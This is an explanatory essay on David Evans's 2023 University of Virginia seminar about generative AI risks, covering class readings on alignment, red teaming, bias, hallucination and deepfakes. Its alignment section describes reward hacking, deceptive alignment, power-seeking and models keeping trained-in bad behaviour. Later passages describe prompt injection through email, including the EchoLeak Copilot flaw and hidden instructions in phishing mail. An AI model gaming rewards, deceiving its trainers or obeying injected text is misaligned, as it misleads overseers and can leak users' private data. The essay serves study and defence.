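# David Evans's 2023 University of Virginia seminar on the risks and benefits of generative AI

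## How the seminar was planned and run

David Evans is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who researches computer security, privacy and adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make learning systems fail and how to defend against them. In autumn 2023 he ran a research seminar there, cs6501, on the risks and benefits of generative AI and large language models. It met for 75 minutes on Monday and Wednesday mornings. Student teams chose most of the readings, led classes and wrote public summaries for the course website. The site is a detailed record of what a technically minded group read and worried about in the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Evans's own opinions are a small part of it.

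### Terms and models

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then respond to a user's written questions and instructions, called prompts. In the University of Virginia's *Prompt Engineering (Week 3)* (2023), students compared prompting with fine-tuning, in which developers further train an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, for everyone who uses it. A prompt doesn't change the weights and affects only the conversation in which it appears. Fine-tuning also needs more computing power and data, so the class favoured prompts where examples are scarce.

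The students tried prompting GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, themselves. They asked it to multiply 7084 by 0.99, gave it a riddle about a box that turns coins into apples, and asked which of "Oregon", "Virginia" and "Wyoming" ends in n. GPT-3.5 got all three wrong at first. Adding more examples to the prompt did not fix the multiplication, but explaining it step by step did. This is close to chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes the intermediate reasoning as well as the answer.

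Developers also train models from human feedback. People rank several outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. In *Week 7*, Liu, Liu and colleagues considered using this method for image generators, but noted that it takes so much of experts' time that it is hard to use on a large scale.

GPT-4 was a stronger OpenAI model than GPT-3.5, and its technical report was on the reading list for week 4. Meta let researchers request the weights of Llama 2, so students could run it on the university's own computers. All three models are now old. The posts' examples of GPT-3.5 failing at arithmetic, and of tricks that got past its safeguards, are findings about a 2023 model and may not apply to current ones.

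Another idea, the threat model, came from security research. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and can do, and who is harmed. Evans pressed the class on this at the end of week 2, when he discussed which attackers are realistic.

### The plan and the rules

Evans announced the course on a welcome page, *Welcome to the LLM Risks Seminar*, which came with a transcript of GPT-4 planning the seminar. Evans added that GPT-4 would not fully plan the actual seminar. The format would combine two earlier courses, a seminar on adversarial machine learning and a course on computing ethics. Evans wanted the class to learn as much as it could about "the potential for both good and harm" from generative AI, and about ways to mitigate the harms, "mostly technically, but including policy".

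The seminar was open to ambitious undergraduates and research-focused graduate students, according to its syllabus, the University of Virginia's *cs6501* (2023). Students did not need a background in machine learning or security, but they had to learn what they lacked mostly on their own. Everyone needed permission to enrol from Evans, who based the decision on what each applicant could contribute to the group.

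Each week a lead team prepared the topic and ran the discussion, and a blogging team of different students wrote it up. Evans had first imagined three or four teams. The team lists from week 7 onward, on the seminar's University of Virginia front page and in the blog posts, name 29 students in six groups. These groups worked in pairs, with each group writing up the class the other led. The group that led week 7 on deepfakes (synthetic or altered media made to pass as real) wrote up week 10 on training data, and the group that wrote up week 7 led week 10. Weeks 8 and 11 were paired in the same way, as were weeks 9 and 12.

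Because the class would study ways of breaking deployed systems, Evans barred students in the syllabus from attacking any system without its owners' permission or using what they learned in ways that others could consider harmful. Anyone in doubt had to ask first. Evans also expected that arguments would touch on deeply held values, and asked students to approach views different from their own with curiosity.

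Evans chose to "strongly encourage" students to use generative AI in any way they found useful, provided that they documented which tools they used, how they used them, and anything interesting that resulted. The university had no general policy yet, but its recommended syllabus wording prohibited AI tools unless the professor gave explicit permission, and the engineering school urged every instructor to state a rule. Evans hoped some groups would try LLMs in their writing and perhaps in their presentations, but warned them that the tools could lead them astray. Evans also remarked that the sudden need for such policies was itself highly relevant to the seminar.

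### One week, from reading list to website

Week 2, for example, covered alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what people value. The students conceded at the outset that the term has no agreed meaning. The required readings (University of Virginia, 2023) were a blog post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann on alignment in deep learning, and two papers on attacks. Deep Ganguli and colleagues studied red teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system behave harmfully so that developers can fix the faults. Andy Zou and colleagues described an automatic way to build jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

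Everyone outside the two teams had to post a written response by 5:29 pm on Sunday, 3 September. The usual way to do this was to answer at least one question about alignment and one about attacks, without repeating a classmate's post. A substantive reply to someone else's comment also counted, as did an observation that the questions had missed. One question was whether an attacker might gain by writing the prompt in a language other than English, since most of Llama 2's training text was English. Another was why a model's harmful answers matter if the same material is freely available online, and whether the effort should go into "aligning users" instead.

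On Monday the class split into three groups for half an hour. Each took one family of machine learning methods and asked what could go wrong in the worst case, how it would realistically happen, and what might prevent it. On Wednesday five groups discussed red teaming for five kinds of harm, from offensive language to leaks of private data. The lead team then explained the jailbreaking paper and showed a video of the attack running on the university's servers. The team also answered the question about languages, saying that a prompt with German instructions had worked.

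The blogging team then followed the steps Evans explained in *Blogging Mechanics*. Students copied the website's files, wrote their page, credited any outside images and gave full references to the papers. They then sent Evans a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the site, with a message that the draft was ready. Evans wrote that "I will probably make some requests for improvements", after which the edited version would go up. Every post followed this procedure, and the published pages do not show which wording came from Evans's edits.

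The posts also contain mismatches with the assigned readings that the review did not remove. The required red teaming paper for week 2 was by Ganguli and colleagues, who had people write the attacks. The University of Virginia post instead describes a method from Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), in which one language model writes the test inputs and a second program flags harmful replies. The lead team had listed only a blog post about that work, as optional reading.

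### Whose views the record contains

The strongest evidence of Evans's views comes from first-person statements in the syllabus, welcome page and blogging instructions, and from the few remarks that posts attribute to Evans by name. The most substantial of these remarks are the closing ones from week 2.

An edited student summary is weaker evidence of Evans's own views, since he could consider it good enough for a class website without agreeing with all of it. In the University of Virginia post on prompts, for example, students wrote that prompting updates no weights, but a few paragraphs later they described in-context learning, which means putting examples in the prompt, as a way of "fine-tuning or training the model". The second statement contradicts the first, and the fact that it survived an edit is not enough reason to attribute it to Evans. Given the AI policy, some of the wording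 may also have come from a chatbot.

Evans offered some initial ideas and helped the lead teams, but largely let them choose the readings. The reading lists are the weakest evidence of anyone's views, because people often assign a paper to argue with it.

The unsigned notes that qualify the text around them, many of them in brackets, are harder to attribute. After a claim in the week 2 post that preventing data leakage might be relatively easy for program code, someone inserted "perhaps, but many would dispute this". After a student group in week 3 called on governments to regulate LLMs, someone added that it is unclear which regulations would be useful or effective. The notes are dry and sceptical, like a professor's corrections. Evans may well have written them, but so could a careful student, which makes them weak evidence about Evans. He almost certainly wrote the introduction to week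 13, on regulation, which is also unsigned, because its writer describes in the first person having presented the class and having given a talk in 2018 on an "Impending AI Apocalypse".

### What the class covered

The calendar below follows the University of Virginia's *Summary of Semester*, with dates from the weekly posts.

| Week | First class | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Attention, transformers and BERT; how developers train LLMs; risks and rewards |
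| 2 | 4 September | Alignment, red teaming, jailbreaks |
| 3 | 11 September | Prompt engineering; stereotypes in model output |
| 4 | 18 September | Capabilities of LLMs; medical uses |
| 5 | 27 September | Hallucination: risks and possible solutions |
| 6 | – | Visit from Anton Korinek, an economist |
| 7 | 9 October | Generative adversarial networks and deepfakes |
| 8 | 16 October | Machine translation |
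| 9 | 23 October | Interpretability |
| 10 | 30 October | Data for training |
| 11 | 6 November | Watermarks for text and images |
| 12 | 13 November | LLM agents, tools and planning |
| 13 | – | Regulating dangerous technologies |
| 14 | 27 November | Multimodal models; ethical AI |

The seminar covered the benefits of generative AI most fully in week 4. For the University of Virginia's *Capabilities of LLMs (Week 4)*, students read about Med-PaLM, a Google model fine-tuned on medical knowledge. It scored 67.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is about 60%, and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%. Compared with physicians, Med-PaLM 2 did better on recall and reasoning but gave more inaccurate or irrelevant information. The students reached no settled view on what should follow from these results. One worry was accountability, because a model,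 unlike a doctor, has no licence to lose if it makes a serious mistake.

The same post repeats a rule of thumb that LLMs typically have more than 20 billion parameters (weights) and fine-tuned models have fewer. This is a poor definition, because the Llama 2 model that Zou and colleagues attacked in the week 2 reading had seven billion, and everyone in the seminar called it an LLM.

The seminar covered machine translation, which gave the class an older technology to compare with LLMs. In *Week 8*, Guo, Hu and colleagues traced its history from the mechanical dictionaries of the 1930s through hand-written rules and statistical methods to neural networks. Most of the class thought the pressing problems were too little training data and text from fields unlike those a system had trained on. The two posts that compare LLMs with specialised translation systems reach different conclusions. In week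 4 the students reported that specialised models generally translate better, while Guo and colleagues wrote that LLMs fine-tuned on general instructions often excel.

Week 9 was devoted to interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model arrives at its output. The class's post covers a method that Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had just published. They took a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, many of which responded to several unrelated things, and re-expressed the neurons' activity as up to 131,072 features that people could interpret more easily. The students thought this more practical than redesigning models to be readable, though it had so far been shown only on a toy model. In an unsigned note, the writer criticized an earlier Anthropic study, in which people judged whether individual neurons had a clear meaning, because it had no control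 and humans find patterns even in randomness.

In week 10, the class discussed training data, including what happens when models learn from text written by other models. In the University of Virginia post for that week, the class also asked whether a larger model could check a smaller one for hallucinations, meaning fluent output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier text or fact. Someone would then have to check that the larger model is reliable.

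The University of Virginia front page has short introductions for the last weeks of the seminar. Students described LLM agents as "the next big thing." These agents are systems built on an LLM that can use outside tools, such as a web browser or a calculator. In week 13, the class looked for analogies between AI and other technologies that governments regulate, and one group proposed tobacco. In week 14, the class discussed CLIP, a model that links images with text, and then a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman on putting ethical principles into practice.

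Privacy had no week of its own, which is a little surprising given Evans's field, but it came up within other topics. In week 2, the students considered private information and copyright together in the exercise on data leakage, though the two are very different problems. In week 4, they had a discussion question on protecting patients' records. Week 10 came closest to focusing on privacy, with a class on detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data, a technique that can expose personal information as well as copied books.

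## September 2023: alignment, stereotypes and realistic attackers

The students had conceded that alignment has no agreed meaning, but they proposed that an AI system should follow the values shared by a large part of the world's population. That settles easy cases, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, but gives little guidance where large groups disagree. The students also cited a study by Feng and colleagues that found political leanings in BERT and ChatGPT, with the caveat that there is no truly neutral position from which to measure them.

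They gave two examples of alignment going wrong. In 2015 Google's image recognition software gave some pictures racist and culturally insensitive labels. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenager and learned from its conversations. Users sent it hateful messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Google's software failed at its task, while Tay worked roughly as Microsoft had designed it, and hostile users exploited the way it learned. Neither failure required a machine with goals of its own, the subject of that week's main reading.

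### Bad advice and bad goals

The three discussion groups considered similar everyday failures. The group on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, worried that a chatbot might give harmful answers to questions about suicide. They blamed bad training data and proposed cleaning the data and reviewing the model before release. The group on LLMs feared that a vulnerable person might die after trusting wrong advice, or that misinformation would spread among people who don't know how unreliable the models are. They wanted narrower models for particular uses, expert review and better-informed users. The third group, on other machine learning methods, imagined a biomedical model proposing harmful compounds to researchers who trusted it blindly. They wanted people involved at every stage.

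In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could work against people. AGI is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual work. They assume that developers build it much as they built GPT-4, by training a large model on data and then on human feedback.

The argument starts with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how trainers assign rewards. In one experiment, human supervisors rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw. The system learned to earn the reward by holding the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. A more capable model that could predict how its supervisors check it might behave well nearly all the time and cheat only where nobody would notice. If supervisors punish the cheating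 they catch, they may just teach the model to cheat more subtly.

A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers intended. Researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys always helped. When they tested it with more keys than boxes, the program kept skilfully collecting keys it didn't need. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence, because making such a system better at planning could make the problem worse.

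The last part of the argument is that a system with a mistaken long-term goal would have a reason to seek power, since money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. It would also have a reason to behave well during training, because high rewards make people more likely to deploy it and leave its goal unchanged. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. If it happened, good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

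Ngo and colleagues admit that many of these concepts are abstract and informal. Small experiments support the first two parts of the argument fairly well, while the third depends more on theory. A version revised after the class met cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well in training and badly at a later date. The bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

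The class and the reading differ most over remedies. All three groups relied on people checking the model, and the third proposed human feedback as a safeguard. According to Ngo and colleagues, the problem starts with human feedback, because it rewards a model for appearing harmless to people who can be fooled. Checking is a sensible remedy for the failures the class had in mind, since a doctor, for example, can see that a chatbot's medical advice is wrong, but it is much less effective against a model that can detect when someone is checking.

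One discussion question proposed giving the model all the rules in the alignment literature and telling it not to try to take control. Ngo and colleagues answer with the example of a model that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a strong search for profit will tend to find schemes that are honest by its definition but not by ours.

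The lead team also introduced the terms inner and outer alignment, but the published definitions are wrong. They define inner alignment as matching the loss function (the score that training tries to improve) to the main objective when the loss function is easy to design, and outer alignment as matching an objective to the desired result when the objective is hard to design. Both describe outer alignment. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which was on the optional reading list. In that paper, outer alignment means closing the gap between the loss function and what the programmers want, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the loss function and the trained model's own objective, if it has one.

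Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A program gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program that learned the second objective will navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the program learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The claw that only seemed to grasp the ball is closer to an outer failure, because its reward was faulty.

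### Red teaming by machine and by hand

The automated method in the class's post comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) flags the harmful answers. Reinforcement learning can then train the first model to write questions whose answers the classifier rates as more harmful, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing.

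Perez and colleagues tried this on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Half a million questions written by a model without special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 in all. Training the model with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40% in one version, but that version's questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. These counts depend on the classifier, which can miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones.

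The class was supposed to read *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on language models. Roughly 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four types: a plain model; a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; a model that drafted sixteen replies and kept the least harmful; and a model trained on human feedback. Only the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The models that chose among sixteen drafts were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

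The students described the wrong paper, and so left out the result that mattered more for a class on alignment. Perez and colleagues showed that a machine can find failures with little effort. Ganguli and colleagues compared defences and found that human feedback gave real protection against hostile users. That partly supports the class's preferred remedy, but it doesn't address Ngo and colleagues' worry about a model that hides its faults.

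The five harms in Wednesday's group exercise also follow Perez and colleagues. On data leakage, the students suggested licensing or paying for training data and filtering the output, and mentioned that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, blocks suggestions that closely match its training data. OpenAI instead made users responsible for what they did with the output. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training text in 1,709 replies. In 821 of these, the words occurred only once in the training data, so a text can leak without being widely copied.

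The group on contact information misunderstood its topic and discussed criminals using LLMs to write phishing emails. Perez and colleagues meant that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a personal mobile number and, in the wrong context, a suicide helpline. Another group said that models may start without bias and pick it up during a conversation, but models also learn bias from their training data. Conversations can make the problem worse, and Perez and colleagues found that one offensive reply tends to lead to more.

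The students covering distributional bias, in which a model treats some groups of people worse than others, asked how to find groups that nobody had thought to test. Perez and colleagues offered a partial solution by having a language model generate thousands of group names. Some names, such as "Gnomes", were useless, so the researchers recommended that people check the results.

### Evans's closing remarks

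The week's last reading was the jailbreaking paper, in which Zou and colleagues found that their attacks worked on a range of models, including commercial ones. Evans asked what "the real threat model" was. He found the examples, such as instructions for a bomb or an anonymous threat, interesting but thought many people might not see them as real threats. Someone who wants to make a bomb can look up how on Google, or use another search engine or a public library if Google blocks the search.

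He suggested that a more practical attack becomes possible when developers connect LLMs to applications that can act, and an attacker controls some of the text the LLMs read. His example was an assistant that answers email, which he thought almost everyone would want. It would need access to all of a person's incoming mail and permission to send messages. An attacker could write an email that tricks the assistant into sending them private information from the person's other emails, or into writing phishing messages based on the person's mail and sending them to contacts from the person's account. Evans said the threats in the red teaming papers mostly seemed impractical and without real victims, but were "interesting proxies" for threats that might be real soon, "if not already".

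His point about Google and libraries was fair for the examples he gave. It was less fair to red teaming in general, because a chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number harms a real person. His point also applies only to information that someone has already published. Ngo and colleagues mention a drug-development AI that people repurposed to design toxins, and a new toxin may not be in any library. The lead team also noticed this example and asked how alignment could stop someone who simply reverses a model's objective.

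Evans's argument is no longer a good general reason not to worry about the strongest models of 2026. These models can carry out long technical tasks, so someone who gets past their safeguards may obtain skilled work as well as facts. Unlike a search engine, a model can write a program, test it, fix what fails and adapt it to a particular target. The argument still holds for well-known facts. For anything more, the risk depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could have done without it.

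His point about email has held up better. The attack he described is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and an early post about it by the programmer Simon Willison was on the optional reading list for the following week. Evans singled out the attack as more practical than the jailbreaks in the assigned papers, and within two years there was a clear case in a commercial product. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an outsider extract private data with a single crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything. This is very close to the first of the two outcomes Evans had described.

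The flaw was real, but criminals may not have used it. Willison (2025) wrote that the security group Aim Labs had reported it in January 2025 and that a fix was out by June. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes a June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none". Attackers have since tried the general method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods against Copilot that December.

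There is also evidence that a good model can resist prompt injection. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval credited much of this to the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist such attacks, and suspected that weaker models would do worse. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the assistant had instructions not to reply to emails, and after about 500 emails it noted that they looked like a coordinated security exercise.

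This kind of resistance may never be complete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that an LLM has no firm boundary between instructions and data because it only predicts what text comes next. David C therefore advises developers to limit the damage by giving a model that reads strangers' emails only the tools they would give a stranger. That limit is a problem for the assistant Evans described, which would be useful because it could read private mail and send messages.

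### Prompts that help and prompts that mislead

Week 3 began with three questions that GPT-3.5 initially failed, which tested arithmetic, common sense and reasoning about symbols. The arithmetic question was 7084 times 0.99, which is 7013.16. The students' successful prompt for the magic box riddle stated that the box could also turn coins into apples. Their prompt for the state names question used examples to show the model that it should work with the last letters of the words. Both prompts gave the model part of the solution, and three questions are too few to show much about a model's ability to reason.

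The lead team asked whether chain-of-thought prompting gives a model that ability at all. The University of Virginia post makes a different and more doubtful claim, that the method explains how a model reached its answer. Later in the same class, the lead team cited research by Turpin and colleagues that contradicts this claim. According to a summary by Ngo and colleagues, when the right answer in the examples was always "A", models wrongly chose "A" again and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Writing out the steps can improve an answer even when those steps don't accurately describe how the model reached it.

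In the class's own example of a misleading prompt, a user asks whether it is plausible that LeBron James, a basketball player, took a corner kick, and adds that they think it is but are curious what the model thinks. This opinion may push the model to agree. Students also noted that a model tends to repeat the label of the last example in its prompt. One mentioned a paper in which examples with random labels, many of them wrong, worked better than no examples, though worse than correctly labeled ones. This suggests that examples help partly by showing a model what kind of answer is wanted.

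### Flattering stereotypes

Wednesday's reading, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), was about bias that sounds like praise. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to describe imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders to make 15 groups, and generated 90 descriptions of each group with each model, 2,700 in all. The students wrote that the model was ChatGPT, but Cheng and colleagues tried ChatGPT separately and left it out of their main results.

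They then looked for words that set each group apart from the "unmarked" groups, White people and men, which English speakers tend to treat as the default and leave unnamed. A word counted if its frequency differed by a statistically significant amount (a z-score above 1.96). For a combined group such as Black women, the word had to distinguish them from both White people and men. This method doesn't need a list of stereotypes drawn up in advance.

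The top words followed familiar stereotypes, though none was negative. Descriptions of Asian women featured "petite" and "almond-shaped", and those of Black women "strength" and "resilience". Descriptions of White people used plainer words, such as "blue" and "fair". Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise still does harm. The image of the strong Black woman, for instance, is linked to psychological distress and poor health, and it makes hardship look normal.

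The researchers also used an existing list of stereotype words to compare the models' descriptions of Black and White people with human-written ones for the same prompt. The models used more of the listed words than people did. But GPT-3.5 used more of the words stereotypically associated with Black people when describing White people than when describing Black people, which shows the weakness of such lists. The list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the model used for both groups. The evidence for the wider claim about stereotypes comes mainly from the researchers' interpretation of the distinguishing words. That interpretation draws on American stereotypes and covers only English text from OpenAI's models.

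The students disagreed about what to do about bias. The first group thought efforts to reduce it could overcompensate, and that people may expect too much of a model that learns from a biased world. The second suggested swapping words such as "male" and "female" in prompts to expose differences in the output, and wanted government rules. The fourth wanted companies like OpenAI to publish their methods so the public could monitor them.

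Cheng and colleagues' results partly support the first group. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people, which looks like a clumsy attempt to counter old stereotypes. But the researchers couldn't establish the cause because OpenAI hadn't published its methods, so the students went too far when they wrote that ChatGPT was "intentionally" trying to create a politically correct atmosphere. The fourth group's proposal was more useful, since nobody outside the company can tell overcorrection from a pattern in the training data without knowing those methods. The second group's test takes little effort and is worth doing, but swapping only gender words would miss stereotypes specific to groups such as Asian women.

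The class named election manipulation, loss of trust in what people read, and too much trust in the models as the biggest risks of LLMs. They also tried to get ChatGPT to produce harmful responses and partly succeeded. Their suggested defences included a disclaimer on sensitive answers, which would not stop someone who wants the harmful content. The University of Virginia post ends with the argument that jailbreaking is a smaller danger than people deliberately training and using an LLM to do harm. That is right about anyone who can retrain a model, since they can remove its safeguards instead of tricking it. The contrast is less clear for everyone else, because deliberate misuse often begins with a jailbreak. Evans's email attack fits neither description, because the person using the model is the victim.

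## Late September to November 2023: false answers, fake images and watermarks

In week 5 the class moved from people who attack or misuse a model to the errors a model makes on its own. Students took their definitions of hallucination from a 2023 draft of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey later published in a journal (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The survey divides hallucinations into three types. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary changes a person's name from Hill to Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier text, as in the survey's example of an answer about the NBA commissioner that begins with Adam Silver and later switches to his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge or can't be checked against it, as when a model names the wrong woman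 as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

Three groups then each tried to provoke one type of hallucination from ChatGPT, according to *Hallucination (Week 5)*. The first told it a story in which one character murdered another, and ChatGPT concluded the opposite, which is a clear input conflict. The second described four or five invented people and how they were connected. ChatGPT often missed connections that followed from the description until the students asked for a fuller answer. This is a weak example of a context conflict, because Zhang and colleagues treat an incomplete answer as a separate problem.

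The third group asked ChatGPT for ⅓ as a decimal and got 0.333. When they asked it to multiply 0.3333 by 3, it confidently answered 1. The exact answer is 0.9999, though a person who took 0.3333 as shorthand for ⅓ might also say 1.

One student objected to including errors that come from alignment, where a model gives users or trainers the answers they want, because the model is then working as intended. The survey's definitions don't depend on the cause of an error. An answer confirming that LeBron James took a corner kick is false even if the model gave it because the user seemed to believe it.

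### Retrieval and DoLa

The second class, on 4 October, covered remedies. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine et al., 2023) describes a way to supply a model with relevant documents as it generates text. In the recommended setup, a program uses the last 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text to search a collection such as Wikipedia. It places the best-matching passage, about 100 words long, before the text. The model uses both to predict the next four tokens, and then the program searches again. The method doesn't require retraining the model. A search based on matching words worked better than three neural search methods.

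They measured the gain mainly in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Retrieval helped about as much as making the model two to three times larger. On Wikipedia articles, for example, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters scored 21.5 with retrieval, while a version with 762 million parameters scored 22.0 without it.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee fewer false statements, however. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor returned to. It named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. One student group also pointed out that retrieval is only as good as the outside information. Retrieval also creates a security risk, since a model that reads strangers' web pages is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as Evans's email assistant.

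*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside text. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's prediction decides the next token. Chuang and colleagues also read predictions from earlier layers. In a 32-layer model, predictions of easy words settled by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates kept changing until the last few. This suggests that factual knowledge affects predictions in the later layers.

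At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then gives each candidate token this score:

score = log(probability in the final layer) − log(probability in the earlier layer)

Tokens that became more likely between the two layers score higher. DoLa rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise a very unlikely token could get the highest score from a tiny change in probability.

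Their example involves Seattle and Olympia, the capital of Washington State. If Seattle has a probability of 40% in both layers and Olympia rises from 5% to 35%, ordinary decoding favours Seattle, but DoLa favours Olympia because it has become seven times more likely.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Across four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. For the smallest model, it rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. Some of the gain came from answering more often. The 33-billion-parameter model declined 38.1% of questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it. Because the test counts a refusal as true, the model's share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Another student group had suggested that models should say "I don't know" more often, but DoLa made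 this model decline fewer questions.

The post also mentions a "dynamic p-value" that shrinks as the model generates text. This value, which is unrelated to the p-value in statistics, limits the model's random choice to the most likely next words. Lowering it makes one error less likely to lead to others.

### Voting and learning from mistakes

Two groups proposed asking the same question several times. One wanted a majority vote to remove unlikely hallucinations, and the other wanted users to choose among the answers. This can catch errors that vary between attempts. But *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn hallucinations", where a model gives the same false fact each time. A vote would keep these errors, and users would see no disagreement among the answers.

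The group that proposed voting also wanted to improve the prompts and context that users provide. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes, lends this some support. It reports that ambiguous or under-specified questions make false output more likely, even from a well-built model trained on good data. Clearer questions should therefore help, but they can't supply a fact the model lacks.

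Some students saw a benefit in hallucinations, which they thought "train" users not to trust a model blindly. This could be true of errors that people notice, like a wrong sum. But people learn nothing from an error they miss, and may trust the model more after an answer that only seemed right. Zhang and colleagues report that even experts in medicine and law find some hallucinations hard to spot. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because rarer mistakes give users fewer warnings and more reason to stop checking. The students also suggested that hallucinations could be useful to someone who wants new ideas, which is more plausible if that person knows the output is invented.

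### Fake images as a game

Week 7 was about software designed to fake images. The class began with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates whether each image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The students acted out the two roles, with one group presenting items such as place names and the other guessing which were real.

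The two networks compete over a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is random noise, G(z) is the image the generator makes from that noise, and E means an average. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. The discriminator is trained to make V large by giving real images a high probability and fakes a low one, while the generator is trained to make V small by producing fakes that get a high probability.

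If the generator reproduces the real distribution of images exactly, the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time, and V equals −log 4, or about −1.39. Liu and colleagues wrote that the two networks will reach an equilibrium. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this only for idealised networks with unlimited capacity, and acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover real ones. As the students also noted, training can fail in practice, for instance when the generator keeps making a few similar images.

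The class learned three ways to spot a GAN-made face: odd colour patterns, reflections that differ between the two eyes, and irregular pupils. One discussion question was whether a new model could learn to hide such flaws. The design of a GAN suggests that it could, because anyone with a copy of an automatic detector can use it as a discriminator and train a generator to fool it. According to a discussion question for week 11, diffusion models, which start with noise and remove a little at each step, had already replaced GANs for nearly all image generation.

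### Ears, lips and blinks

Wednesday's reading, *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Aural and Oral Dynamics* (Agarwal and Farid, 2021), describes a way to detect lip-sync deepfakes from the movement of the ears. Moving the jaw slightly changes the shape of the ear. Lip-sync software alters the mouth to fit new speech but leaves the ears alone, so they still move with the original words.

Agarwal and Farid downloaded 64 videos of Joe Biden, Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg. They tracked the horizontal and vertical movement of three parts of the ear, and correlated each movement with the opening of the lips and the loudness of the voice, which gave 12 correlations for every ten-second segment. They made simple training fakes by pairing the ear movements from one segment with the mouth and sound from another, and trained a classifier on 80% of the videos. They tested it on the rest,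 on 24 GAN-made fakes that were more convincing, and on three fakes from the internet.

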